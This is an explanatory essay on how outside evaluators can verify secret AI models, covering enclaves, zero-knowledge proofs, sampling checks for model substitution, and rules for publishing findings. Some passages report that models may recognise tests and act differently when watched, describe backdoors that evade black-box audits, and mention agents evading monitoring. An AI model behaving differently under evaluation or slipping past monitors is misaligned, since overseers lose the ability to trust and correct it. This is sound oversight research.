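A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor. It encrypts the data it is working on, so even the machine's owner can't read that data. It can also issue a signed statement identifying the program it is running. The signature depends on a key the manufacturer built into the chip.

To evaluate a model this way, the developer and the evaluator agree on a test program, and both inspect its code. The enclave loads the program and signs a fingerprint of it. Once both sides have checked the signature, the developer sends its weights and the evaluator sends its questions, encrypted so that only the enclave can decrypt them. The program compares the weights with the developer's earlier commitment, runs the model on the questions, and releases only the score.

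*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) describes a prototype of such a system and tests it on Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta had published. The prototype is for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other, and it also lets users verify later that they are talking to a model that passed. In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, ran a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The pilot was closer to a real evaluation, but it was a small proof of concept that used a public model in place of Claude.

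Enclaves are much faster than the purely mathematical methods because the model runs more or less normally inside them. However, Charnock and colleagues note that all parties have to be online at the same time, and they think enclaves and similar tools must become more efficient and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. Developers may make some of these improvements for their own benefit. Anthropic, for example, has studied related technology in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* as a way to protect its weights and its users' data.

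Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, their own reading of the test program, and whoever has physical control of the machine. The Italian company noze, in *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, says that hardware attestation is available now, but that the guarantee for Nvidia's H100 chip does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This exception matters because the machine would probably be in the developer's own building. In October 2025, academic researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves by monitoring the traffic between processor and memory. A neutral data centre would reduce this risk, but the developer would then have to send its weights there.

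An enclave that releases only a score also limits what the evaluator can learn. If the model scores 40%, the evaluator can't read the answers to find out whether the model answered the other questions wrong or refused to answer them. The two sides could agree to release some answers, but these might reveal the questions to the developer.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, Alice can convince Bob, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Bob puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Alice says whether he swapped them, and they repeat the test 20 times. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Bob is convinced that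 the colours differ, but he still doesn't know what colour either ball is.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to evaluations. A zkSNARK is a compact zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth like Alice and Bob's. The developer commits to its weights, runs the model on a set of questions, and produces a proof that the committed weights gave those answers. It can then publish an attestation that the model got, say, 87 out of 100, and anyone can check this without seeing the weights.

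This scheme requires trust only in the mathematics and the software, not in a chip manufacturer or a neutral building. But its questions are public, so it protects the developer's secret and not the evaluator's. The evaluator can partly fix this by committing to its questions in advance and revealing them only after the developer has committed to its model. The developer then runs the model on the questions. It can't have trained that model on them, but it can train its next model on them. If experts spent a year writing questions about biological weapons, an enclave would be a better choice, because this scheme would use the questions up on a single model.

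Computing time has been a bigger obstacle. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best zero-knowledge checks as thousands of times slower than running the model normally, and infeasible for large models. At 2,000 times slower, an hour of testing would take 83 days.

### FlashProve

Provable inference attaches a proof to individual replies so that a user or evaluator can check which model wrote them. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic announced FlashProve, which reduced the overhead of this process to below 100 times, at least for one model, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Anthropic's Frontier Red Team developed the system with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare.

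*AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research group FAR.AI, says that proving which model version is running is technically feasible and commercially useful. Developers have their own reason to want such proof, since it could reveal tampering by an intruder. Anthropic has publicly promised to build a prototype.

FlashProve has an offline phase and an online phase, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). In the offline phase, the provider publishes a commitment to one exact set of weights. In the online phase, for each request, a graphics processor (GPU) produces a proof that the committed model generated the reply. The check fails if someone has substituted another model or altered the text.

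Anthropic tested the system on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main measurements:

| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
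| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with running the model normally | About 72 times as much across runs, and about 94 times at the heaviest load |

The speed of 110 tokens per second comes from proving 24 requests together. Razzaq reports about 17 tokens per second for a single request, so proving a full-length one would take about a minute. The earlier system VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

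These speeds make a short evaluation practical. Suppose an evaluator asks 500 questions, and each question and its answer total 1,024 tokens. One H100 could prove all 500 in about 78 minutes, and the evaluator could check the proofs on an ordinary processor in less than two and a half hours. At VerInf's speed, generating the proofs would take about 305 days.

FlashProve can't handle more than 1,024 tokens at a time. An AI agent that spends hours trying to break into a practice computer system processes far more text, and such tests are among the most important for safety. Attestable, a start-up, claims 53 tokens per second for a smaller model on a sequence of about 16,000 tokens. But noze notes that nobody outside the company could repeat Attestable's tests as of 12 August, whereas Anthropic has published its code.

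FlashProve also doesn't yet fit the way companies run their models. It covers a version of Maverick that calculates with whole numbers and always chooses the most likely next token. Commercial services normally use floating-point numbers, which are rounded slightly differently, and often choose among likely tokens at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 replies from ordinary inference with the whole-number version, and none matched that version's top choice at every position. An honest provider using ordinary software would therefore fail the strict check. A looser policy tolerates some mismatches, but passing it doesn't establish how the provider generated the text.

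The proofs hide a model's weights but not its architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from METR by default. Someone who measured how long each proof took might also learn something about the weights. Anthropic left that risk for later, according to Infobae. A developer would presumably want both problems solved before using the system on its most valuable model.

Claude helped write the FlashProve software, and Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The team therefore wrote proofs of the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks the proofs (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree, so someone still has to compare them by hand. The fast checking program has no formal guarantee, though it agreed with the slower Lean one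 on every test proof.

Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress" and has not announced any plan to use FlashProve in its commercial services. If a developer did adopt something like it, customers would need to get the model's fingerprint from someone other than the provider. An evaluator's report could include the fingerprint of the model it tested, and customers could then check whether they were getting the same model.

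### How many replies to check

No commercial service would use 72 times the normal computing time on every reply, but an evaluator can learn a lot from a random sample. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to the developer's computing time. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a system that checks a small fraction of requests to catch providers who substitute cheaper models or overcharge. It reports that these checks reduce the number of requests a service can handle by less than 1%.

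Suppose that another model answers 1% of requests and that checking one of those requests always detects the substitution. A check of one randomly chosen request misses the substitution with probability 0.99, so *n* independent checks all miss it with probability 0.99ⁿ. With 300 checks this is about 0.049, which gives the evaluator about a 95% chance of catching the developer at least once. The same 300 checks work about as well for a billion requests as for a million.

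| Share of requests answered by another model | Checks needed for a 95% chance of detection | Chance of detection with 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3% |

A company that substitutes a cheaper model to save money has to do it often, so a few hundred checks should catch it. A developer that wanted to hide one dangerous use of an unapproved model might need to run that model only once in 10,000 requests, and 300 checks would probably miss it.

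If a check recognises the other model only half the time, the evaluator needs about twice as many checks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with a similar trade-off. It reduces the work needed for each proof by checking only a sample of the model's calculations. One check can therefore miss cheating, but repeated queries make detection more likely.

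These checks fail if the developer can recognise the evaluator's requests. It can then send those requests to the approved model and all others to a different one, and 300,000 checks would not detect this. The developer might identify the evaluator by an account name, a network address or a familiar set of questions. Using ordinary customer accounts would help the evaluator hide its identity.

A better method might be to choose which replies to check after the developer has sent them. This should be possible because FlashProve can produce its proofs after the replies are sent. The evaluator would pick at random from all requests, not just its own. The developer would first have to commit to its full list of requests and replies, because otherwise it could leave out the ones it didn't want anyone to check.

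### Detecting substitution without proofs

Evaluators can already look for substitution without better cryptography. *Model Equality Testing* (Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. At 11 of the 31, the answers differed by more than chance would explain. Such a difference doesn't prove fraud, since a provider may have compressed the model to cut costs or configured it badly. But an evaluator's findings about the original model may not apply to the altered one.

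A similar test could work for a secret model. The evaluator would save a large set of answers during its evaluation and later compare them with answers from the public service. This requires little cooperation from the developer, but it would also flag routine updates and is easier to evade than a cryptographic proof. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests based only on a model's text have trouble catching subtle substitutions and providers who adapt to the test.

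A checker that can run the model has more precise tools. *TOPLOC* stores a compact fingerprint of activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. In its tests, it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. Another method, Activation-DiFR, listed by the research training programme MATS, can almost perfectly identify a model compressed to four bits from two tokens of output. Both methods suit published weights, or an evaluator with a copy of the secret weights in an enclave, but they wouldn't help an ordinary customer of a company that keeps its weights private.

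### Models adjusted to pass

A developer doesn't need to swap models if it can adjust the real one to pass the audit. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Augustin Godinot and colleagues considered a web platform that could alter its model in response to an audit of, for example, whether the model treats groups of people equally. They proved that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing audit questions beats choosing them at random.

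Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 questions at random after the developer has committed to the model. If the model passes all of them, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than about three in 1,000 questions of that kind. The commitment prevents the developer from adjusting the model after seeing the questions.

Random questions will usually miss very rare failures, so evaluators also have to search for unusual situations that might cause them, and keep those tests secret. Even this may not catch a determined developer. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's output, in a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). An evaluator with only black-box access to the original and altered models couldn't feasibly find even one input on which they differed. The result is theoretical and doesn't show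 that any developer has done this, but it means that valid proofs of a model's fingerprint and score don't rule out a backdoor.

### Poor tests, undeclared models and test awareness

Cryptography can prove that a particular model got 12% on a test of biological knowledge, but not that the test measures whether the model could help someone make a weapon. With better prompts, the same model might get 60%, and a proof of that score would be just as valid. A developer could prove both scores and publish the lower one. The evaluator can prevent this by committing to the number of runs and the prompts before testing starts, but it still has to choose good prompts.

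The developer may also have undeclared models. A proof covers only the model in the commitment, so it can't show whether a second model is running on other computers. An evaluator could compare the computing time the declared models used with the developer's total computing budget and ask about any large difference, but it would still have to trust the developer's figure for the total. Ruling out serious deception of this kind is part of the highest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose, which isn't yet feasible.

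Finally, the right model may behave differently when someone is testing it. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but it could, and newer models may well be better at recognising tests. None of the methods above would detect a change in behaviour, because the weights are the same in both situations. The evaluator would have to study records of ordinary use. A proof attached to each recorded reply could show that nobody had edited it afterwards, but not whether someone had deleted the rest of the conversation.

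## Publishing findings when the evidence is secret

An evaluator that has read a developer's internal records knows far more than the public does and must decide how much to disclose. The developer usually has a say in this decision. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company itself does. Even if it fully achieves this, customers, rivals and most governments will learn only what the evaluator is free to publish.

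### Vouching or showing

An evaluator can publish only its conclusion, or it can also publish the evidence so that readers can judge for themselves. Suppose an evaluator plants 40 fake acts of sabotage in a developer's systems, and the monitoring software misses 12. The evaluator could write that the monitoring seems adequate based on private tests, or it could publish the two numbers. Readers can't check either statement, so they have to trust that the evaluator isn't lying. But with the numbers, they can decide whether a 30% miss rate is acceptable.

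Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research makes the same distinction. He uses "evidence-laundering" for cases where a conclusion depends on facts that the report doesn't state, though he doesn't mean the term as an insult and expects to replace it. Stating a fact that readers can't verify doesn't count as laundering. By his classification, METR laundered Anthropic's secrets when it reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, but CAISI's evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek involved no laundering.

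Evaluators also keep secrets of their own, which Shlegeris says include most tests of dangerous capabilities. An evaluator may report that a model did badly on a test of biological knowledge but withhold the questions because they could help a criminal. Readers then have to trust that the questions were good.

### The case for publishing the evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Ajeya Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. She thinks it is premature to talk of verifying developers' safety claims, because most are too vague to verify and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An evaluator that announces "the risk is low" is therefore giving its opinion on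 an open scientific question.

Cotra would rather have evaluators work like scientists, who form hypotheses, look for evidence in many ways, and show it to their colleagues. She calls this approach "evidence transparency". Readers would still have to trust the evaluator not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgment on hard questions.

Cotra expects developers themselves to benefit. Competitors find it socially and legally awkward to share details in private, and past attempts to arrange private exchanges between companies ran into difficulties. They learn from one another's public documents instead. Cotra often talks to researchers at AI companies who study other companies' system cards and risk reports to learn how to train or monitor a model, but the documents rarely contain enough detail for them to copy the methods.

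Publication would also let scientists outside the companies help set safety standards. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they stand to gain much less than company employees from moving fast, so they would probably weigh safety against speed differently.

Published evidence lets readers judge the evaluators. A firm on friendly terms with a developer can easily write that the developer's safeguards are adequate, but this is harder if the firm must also show what it tested and what happened. This is probably Cotra's most important point for anyone commissioning an evaluation. Gujarat's pollution board, by contrast, had no easy way to spot careless auditors.

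Cotra accepts that full transparency isn't possible. METR's Hugging Face report included an appendix on methods, but not the researchers' prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as she can. This seems too generous, because readers saw the evidence that the researchers selected, after OpenAI had redacted non-public information. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Many of those edits may have improved it, but readers can't compare the two versions.

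Her argument also works better for some kinds of evidence than others. If a rival copies a good monitoring system from a published report, everyone is safer, which isn't true of a technique that speeds up research. A source with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that the information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what is needed to judge a model's risks. For that evidence, the evaluator can either vouch for its conclusion or find someone else who is allowed to see the evidence.

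### The case for confidential channels

Governments sometimes know that another country is breaking international rules but hesitate to report it. Publishing a spy satellite's photograph of a hidden nuclear plant, for example, would show the other country how good the satellite is and what to hide from it. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, argues that an international organisation can solve this problem if it can receive the secret, act on it, and keep it from everyone else.

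Carnegie and Carson tested whether governments share more intelligence when it is better protected, using new data on what they gave to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. After the agency became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The study was not an experiment, and the agency also gained wider inspection powers in the 1990s, so confidentiality may explain only part of these changes. *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), a book by the same researchers, extends the argument to war crimes, trade and foreign investment. Trade and investment are closer to AI because the secrets are often commercial.

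Some evaluators already have rules for protecting secrets. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted to a small internal group. The rules mainly guard against leaks through conversation and computer systems, but they also reduce the damage a disloyal employee can do by limiting who knows what. If Carnegie and Carson are right, a developer should be willing to show more to an evaluator with such rules than to one without.

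The nuclear comparison is limited, though, because a government that shares satellite pictures wants the agency to catch someone else, while a developer that opens its records is mostly giving evidence about itself. Confidentiality removes the developer's fear of leaks but not its fear of what the evaluator will conclude. The argument fits better when an employee or a rival has evidence of a developer's misconduct and is afraid to publish it.

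The atomic agency could also send inspectors and report a country to the UN Security Council, but METR has no comparable powers. If METR learns of a danger and can neither publish it nor act on it, the information gap narrows only for METR. A regulator would be a more useful recipient of secret evidence. Carnegie and Carson also warn that confidentiality gives the governments with the best intelligence a subtle influence over the organisation, because they choose what to share with it. Developers would have the same influence over an evaluator or regulator that depended on voluntary disclosures.

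These problems don't rule out confidential channels, but they are a reason to reserve them for evidence that would do harm if published. For example, an evaluator could tell a regulator exactly how much computing power a model used and publish only a rough range. It would have much less reason to hide how many times an agent had evaded monitoring.

### What the companies promised and what they sought

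In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two people said that by 8 October, Anthropic's position had softened in its talks with some evaluators.

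METR published its own approach on 14 October. NDTV reports that METR asked developers for timely publication and for openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced that it had given METR access and could not veto METR's findings. Press coverage can't fully explain the change in Anthropic's position, which began before Reuters published its story, although reporters may already have been asking questions.

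Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that "significant control" did not describe all of its discussions, and that its past evaluators had controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether there were major redactions. The usefulness of that disclosure depends partly on who decides which redactions are major.

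Controlling what evaluators publish only partly addresses the companies' worry about leaks to rivals, since an evaluator could still pass on a secret in conversation. Confidentiality rules like METR's and cooling-off periods address that risk more directly. One of Reuters' sources said the two sides had also discussed having the developer's employees observe evaluators at work, which might prevent leaks but would probably discourage staff from speaking openly.

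Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards exist for how embedded evaluators should report what they find. Until standards exist, each contract sets its own reporting rules, and a chief executive's promise does not reliably indicate what those rules are.

### Publication terms, from worst to best for readers

#### Full veto

Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio works under this rule and has already published a pilot review of one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports. But readers of that review can't know whether Anthropic would have approved a much harsher one.

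Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. An inexperienced evaluator may well make mistakes, but Anthropic could correct them through comments alone. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic lists four things evaluators need, including freedom to publish their observations without prior restrictions. SecureBio's terms don't meet that condition. Anthropic may relax them later, but a contract could make the approval requirement expire automatically after an evaluator's first report.

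Less obvious contract terms can also let a company block publication. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely use such clauses, but if "confidential" covers everything an evaluator learns on the premises, the company can veto the publication of nearly all the evidence. A right to withdraw can have a similar effect. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could keep its results out of the report by leaving partway through, for any reason.

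#### Redactions that the evaluator may not mention

According to CNA, METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary of a 61-page report from their pilot review at OpenAI, gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information, and could not independently disclose the redactions.

Under a rule like this, readers can't tell a complete account from one that is missing its most important paragraph. In one respect this is worse than a veto, because readers might at least notice that a report was never published.

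METR's *Frontier Risk Report* was somewhat better. The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR admits that this judgment was subjective and that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note. But METR kept control of the final text. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their approval, and made only minor edits and additions in response.

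Disclosing only the important redactions saves readers from a long list of trivial ones. However, an evaluator could easily mention all the redactions in one sentence and discuss only the important ones. Readers would then know whether anything had been redacted from the report.

#### Redactions that the evaluator may disclose or dispute

When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so, and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR put these disclosures at the top of its review and described all the redactions that were important to its conclusions.

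An evaluator can also judge the redactions in a developer's own report. METR (2026) did this in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR had the unredacted report, so it could compare it with the redacted version. Its criteria included how much Anthropic had removed and whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly. It also tried to mark where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. Readers who didn't trust METR could then give those passages less weight.

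Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, are similar but less clear about disputes. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. The ban on removing unfavourable findings is weaker than it sounds, because a developer can nearly always find another reason for a deletion. For example, a list of attempts to evade monitoring is unfavourable but also contains confidential details of the monitoring system.

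Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish information on an OpenAI employee's word alone. Suppose an engineer says that her team switched off monitoring for two weeks in September. Apollo can look for independent proof, such as a record of the monitor's settings, and publish what it finds. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the information in a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

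The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can misremember and a false accusation in a public report could do real damage. But it also lets the company under examination decide whether to confirm testimony against itself. Readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something about monitoring, which wouldn't tell them whether the engineer was right. It would help if OpenAI had to confirm a statement, deny it, or say that it didn't know, because a false denial would be riskier for the company than a refusal to answer.

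Other limits apply to whole subjects. Mowshowitz notes that Transluce won't be able to share results about OpenAI's internal-only models with the public. Outsiders can test the released models themselves, so the ban covers the results they are least able to get any other way. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October argue that the November arrangements make it easy for the company to hide what it wants.

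#### Redactions only in narrow categories

METR now has the best publication terms of any evaluator discussed here. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports on the company's risks, incidents and practices, and can require redactions only of information in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier can also publish without approval and challenge redactions.

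If the categories are defined in advance, the developer can't invent a reason for secrecy after seeing the findings. This protection is weaker when the categories are broad. Redacting "the dollar cost of a training run" removes a number, while redacting "training information" could remove most of what an evaluator has learned about why a model misbehaves. Even a narrow category can cover the evidence a reader needs, such as evidence of how fast a developer's research is moving. Anthropic still had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November review, which came out three weeks after the company announced the new terms, so the review doesn't show how well the narrower rule works.

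An evaluator's right to dispute redactions can discourage unjustified ones even if the evaluator seldom uses it. If Anthropic deletes text without a good reason, it can expect a public complaint from METR, the only outsider that has read the text. But METR needs Anthropic's goodwill, so it may not complain about every deletion it disagrees with.

### How a veto changes the meaning of silence

Readers can still notice that no report appeared when a developer uses a veto to block a warning. As an invented example, suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer has a serious safety problem. The evaluator reports a problem in 70% of cases where one exists and, by mistake, in 10% of cases where none does. Innocent causes, such as a shortage of staff, prevent half of all planned reports from appearing.

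Of 1,000 such developers, 300 have a serious problem. The evaluator finds a problem at 210 of those 300 and at 70 of the other 700. Half of these warnings are published, 105 about developers with a serious problem and 35 about developers without one, so a reader who sees a warning should put the chance of a serious problem at 105 out of 140, or 75%. If nobody has a veto, a missing report should leave the reader's estimate at 30%, because 150 of the 500 missing reports concern developers with a serious problem.

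If developers veto every warning, the 140 warnings that would have appeared join the 500 reports that were already missing. Of these 640 cases without a report, 150 + 105 = 255 are bad, so a reader who sees no report would raise their estimate of the chance that a case is bad to about 40%.

| What the reader sees | Chance of a serious problem, if nobody has a veto | Chance of a serious problem, if developers veto every warning |
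|---|---|---|
| A warning | 75% | Never appears |
| A report that finds no problem | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| No report | 30% | 40% |

A reader who does this calculation won't be badly wrong on average, but can't tell the 140 vetoed cases from the 500 innocent ones. A regulator that intervenes when the chance of a serious problem exceeds 50% would act on a published warning but not on silence, so the veto would let all 140 developers avoid intervention.

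The veto also harms developers that have nothing to hide. With it, readers on average give a good developer a 28% chance of having a serious problem, up from 24% without it, and a bad developer a 36% chance, down from 43%. A careful developer should therefore be willing to give up its veto, even though the evaluator might occasionally issue a false warning about that developer.

Silence would be much more informative if fewer reports went missing for innocent reasons. If 10% went missing this way instead of half, silence under a veto would raise the reader's estimate to about 62%. This is a strong argument for announcing each evaluation at the start, with a publication date. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. Customers would soon notice a missing quarterly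 report, but they may never hear about a one-off evaluation that the developer suppressed. GovAI also wants evaluators to have clear ways to escalate a concern, which they would need if they found something too urgent to wait for the next report.

If the evaluator is allowed to announce that the developer vetoed its report, the veto achieves very little. In the example, developers veto only warnings, so the announcement would raise the reader's estimate to 75%, just as the warning would. But the reader still wouldn't know what the problem was.

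Published reports are less reliable when evaluators can't mention redactions. Suppose developers can't block publication but can use hidden redactions to turn half of the 140 warnings into reports that seem to find no problem. The number of such reports would rise from 360 to 430, and the chance of a serious problem despite such a report would rise from 12.5% to about 23%. This would also hurt developers that redacted nothing, since readers couldn't tell their reports from the others.

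These calculations assume that readers know a report was planned and draw the right conclusion when it doesn't appear. Players in the laboratory game on disclosure judged withheld information too favorably, and busy customers and officials may do the same. It is safer to require the evaluator to explain why something is missing than to rely on readers to work it out.

The evaluator faces a similar problem when a developer withholds evidence. Shlegeris asks whether the evaluator should give its best guess or assume the worst. If it gives its best guess, a developer with unusually bad results gains by hiding them. If it assumes the worst, its ratings are no longer honest estimates, and the developer can tell its staff that the evaluator has no idea what is going on. AI Lab Watch, a website that graded AI companies on safety, initially rated Google poorly on security because the company had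 disclosed little about it. Shlegeris says some people at Google DeepMind trusted the ratings less as a result.

An evaluator could avoid much of this by publishing its best guess along with a list of the evidence it asked for and didn't get. For example, it could say that it puts the chance of a serious problem at 20%, that it never saw the logs of internal use, and that those logs could have raised the figure to 50%. Readers who distrust the developer could use the 50% figure, and the developer's staff couldn't easily dismiss the 20% estimate as punishment for withholding the logs.

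### What a report must state

METR has said its reports from Anthropic will describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work. Someone commissioning an evaluation can go further and write the following items into the contract, so that the developer can't later object to them as confidential:

- **Scope.** The report should give the exact claim the evaluator checked, the models and dates it covers, and any related questions the evaluator left out or the developer ruled out. "We examined five models used by staff between September and November" is enough to tell a reader that a sixth model might exist.
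- **Access.** Readers need to know what the evaluator requested, what it received and when, and how it chose the employees it interviewed. If the developer refused to confirm something an employee said, the report should mention the refusal.
- **Redactions.** Even a report without redactions should say so. Otherwise it should state how many there were, roughly what kind of information they removed, the developer's reason for each kind, and whether the evaluator agreed. It should also disclose any changes to emphasis or tone that the evaluator made at the developer's request.
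- **Their effect on the conclusions.** The evaluator should name each finding that depends on missing evidence and say whether a reader who saw only the published text could reasonably reach a different one. "Some information has been removed" doesn't tell readers whether they lost a street address or the main reason for believing that the model is safe.
- **Who could have stopped publication.** This includes anyone with a right to approve the report, withdraw from the evaluation or delay the release, even if nobody used it. A favourable report that the developer could have blocked is weaker evidence than the same report from an evaluator that was free to publish whatever it found.

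## What outside reviews of developers' risk claims have added

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims with growing access. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of the company's risk reports, a joint report on four developers, and a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Some of this work gave readers facts or arguments they could weigh for themselves. Elsewhere, readers could only rely on the evaluator's judgment instead of the developer's, which helps if the evaluator is less biased but gives them nothing to check.

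### The first two reviews

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a trial report on "sabotage risk", the danger that its models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It judged this risk to be very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), while the public could read only the redacted text. METR could therefore tell whether the argument depended on a deleted passage. Readers who suspected Anthropic of deleting the awkward parts now had a second opinion on them, but they still couldn't check those parts themselves, so they mostly had to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

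Anthropic wrote another sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed two versions of it, one dated 11 February and a revision received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revision. METR also had access to five passages that were not public.

This time METR had its own evidence. It had already estimated the time horizons of several Claude models, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. It also had preliminary results from unreleased tests. These results shaped its view of how capable the models were and how prone they were to cheating. Because Anthropic had not produced the time horizons, readers could compare them with the company's account of what Opus 4.6 could do, which somewhat reduced their uncertainty. They still had to trust METR about the five passages and the unreleased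 tests.

### A conclusion that outran its evidence

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report assessed the risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research and development in some field, with catastrophic results. The company called this risk very low. It published its argument and a summary of a survey of staff who used the model. It withheld its tests of AI research ability and its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, though METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company.

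In May, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim, in large part because of problems with the survey. Too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and METR disliked how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to surveys of this kind.

A survey of only a few employees leaves much uncertainty about what the rest think. If 15 randomly chosen employees answer and none thinks the model could replace a researcher, up to about 18% of the whole staff could still think so, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 such answers, that limit would fall to about 3%. In a small sample, a single answer also changes the result noticeably, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

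METR criticized a gap in Anthropic's reasoning that was more serious than the miscount. Anthropic had focused on whether a model could fully automate research and had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research long before then. Three months later, METR was at the company measuring that speedup.

Yet METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, although it wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own evaluations had suggested that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated such a field. Any outsider can check for public reports, but their absence is weak evidence about what happens inside a company.

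METR's review reduced uncertainty by showing readers that Anthropic's argument was weaker than it looked, but that its conclusion was probably still right. Readers can follow most of METR's objections without seeing confidential information. However, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* acknowledges that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence. Anyone commissioning a similar review should ask for that judgment, because only someone who has seen the evidence can give it.

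### The August report, in public and in private

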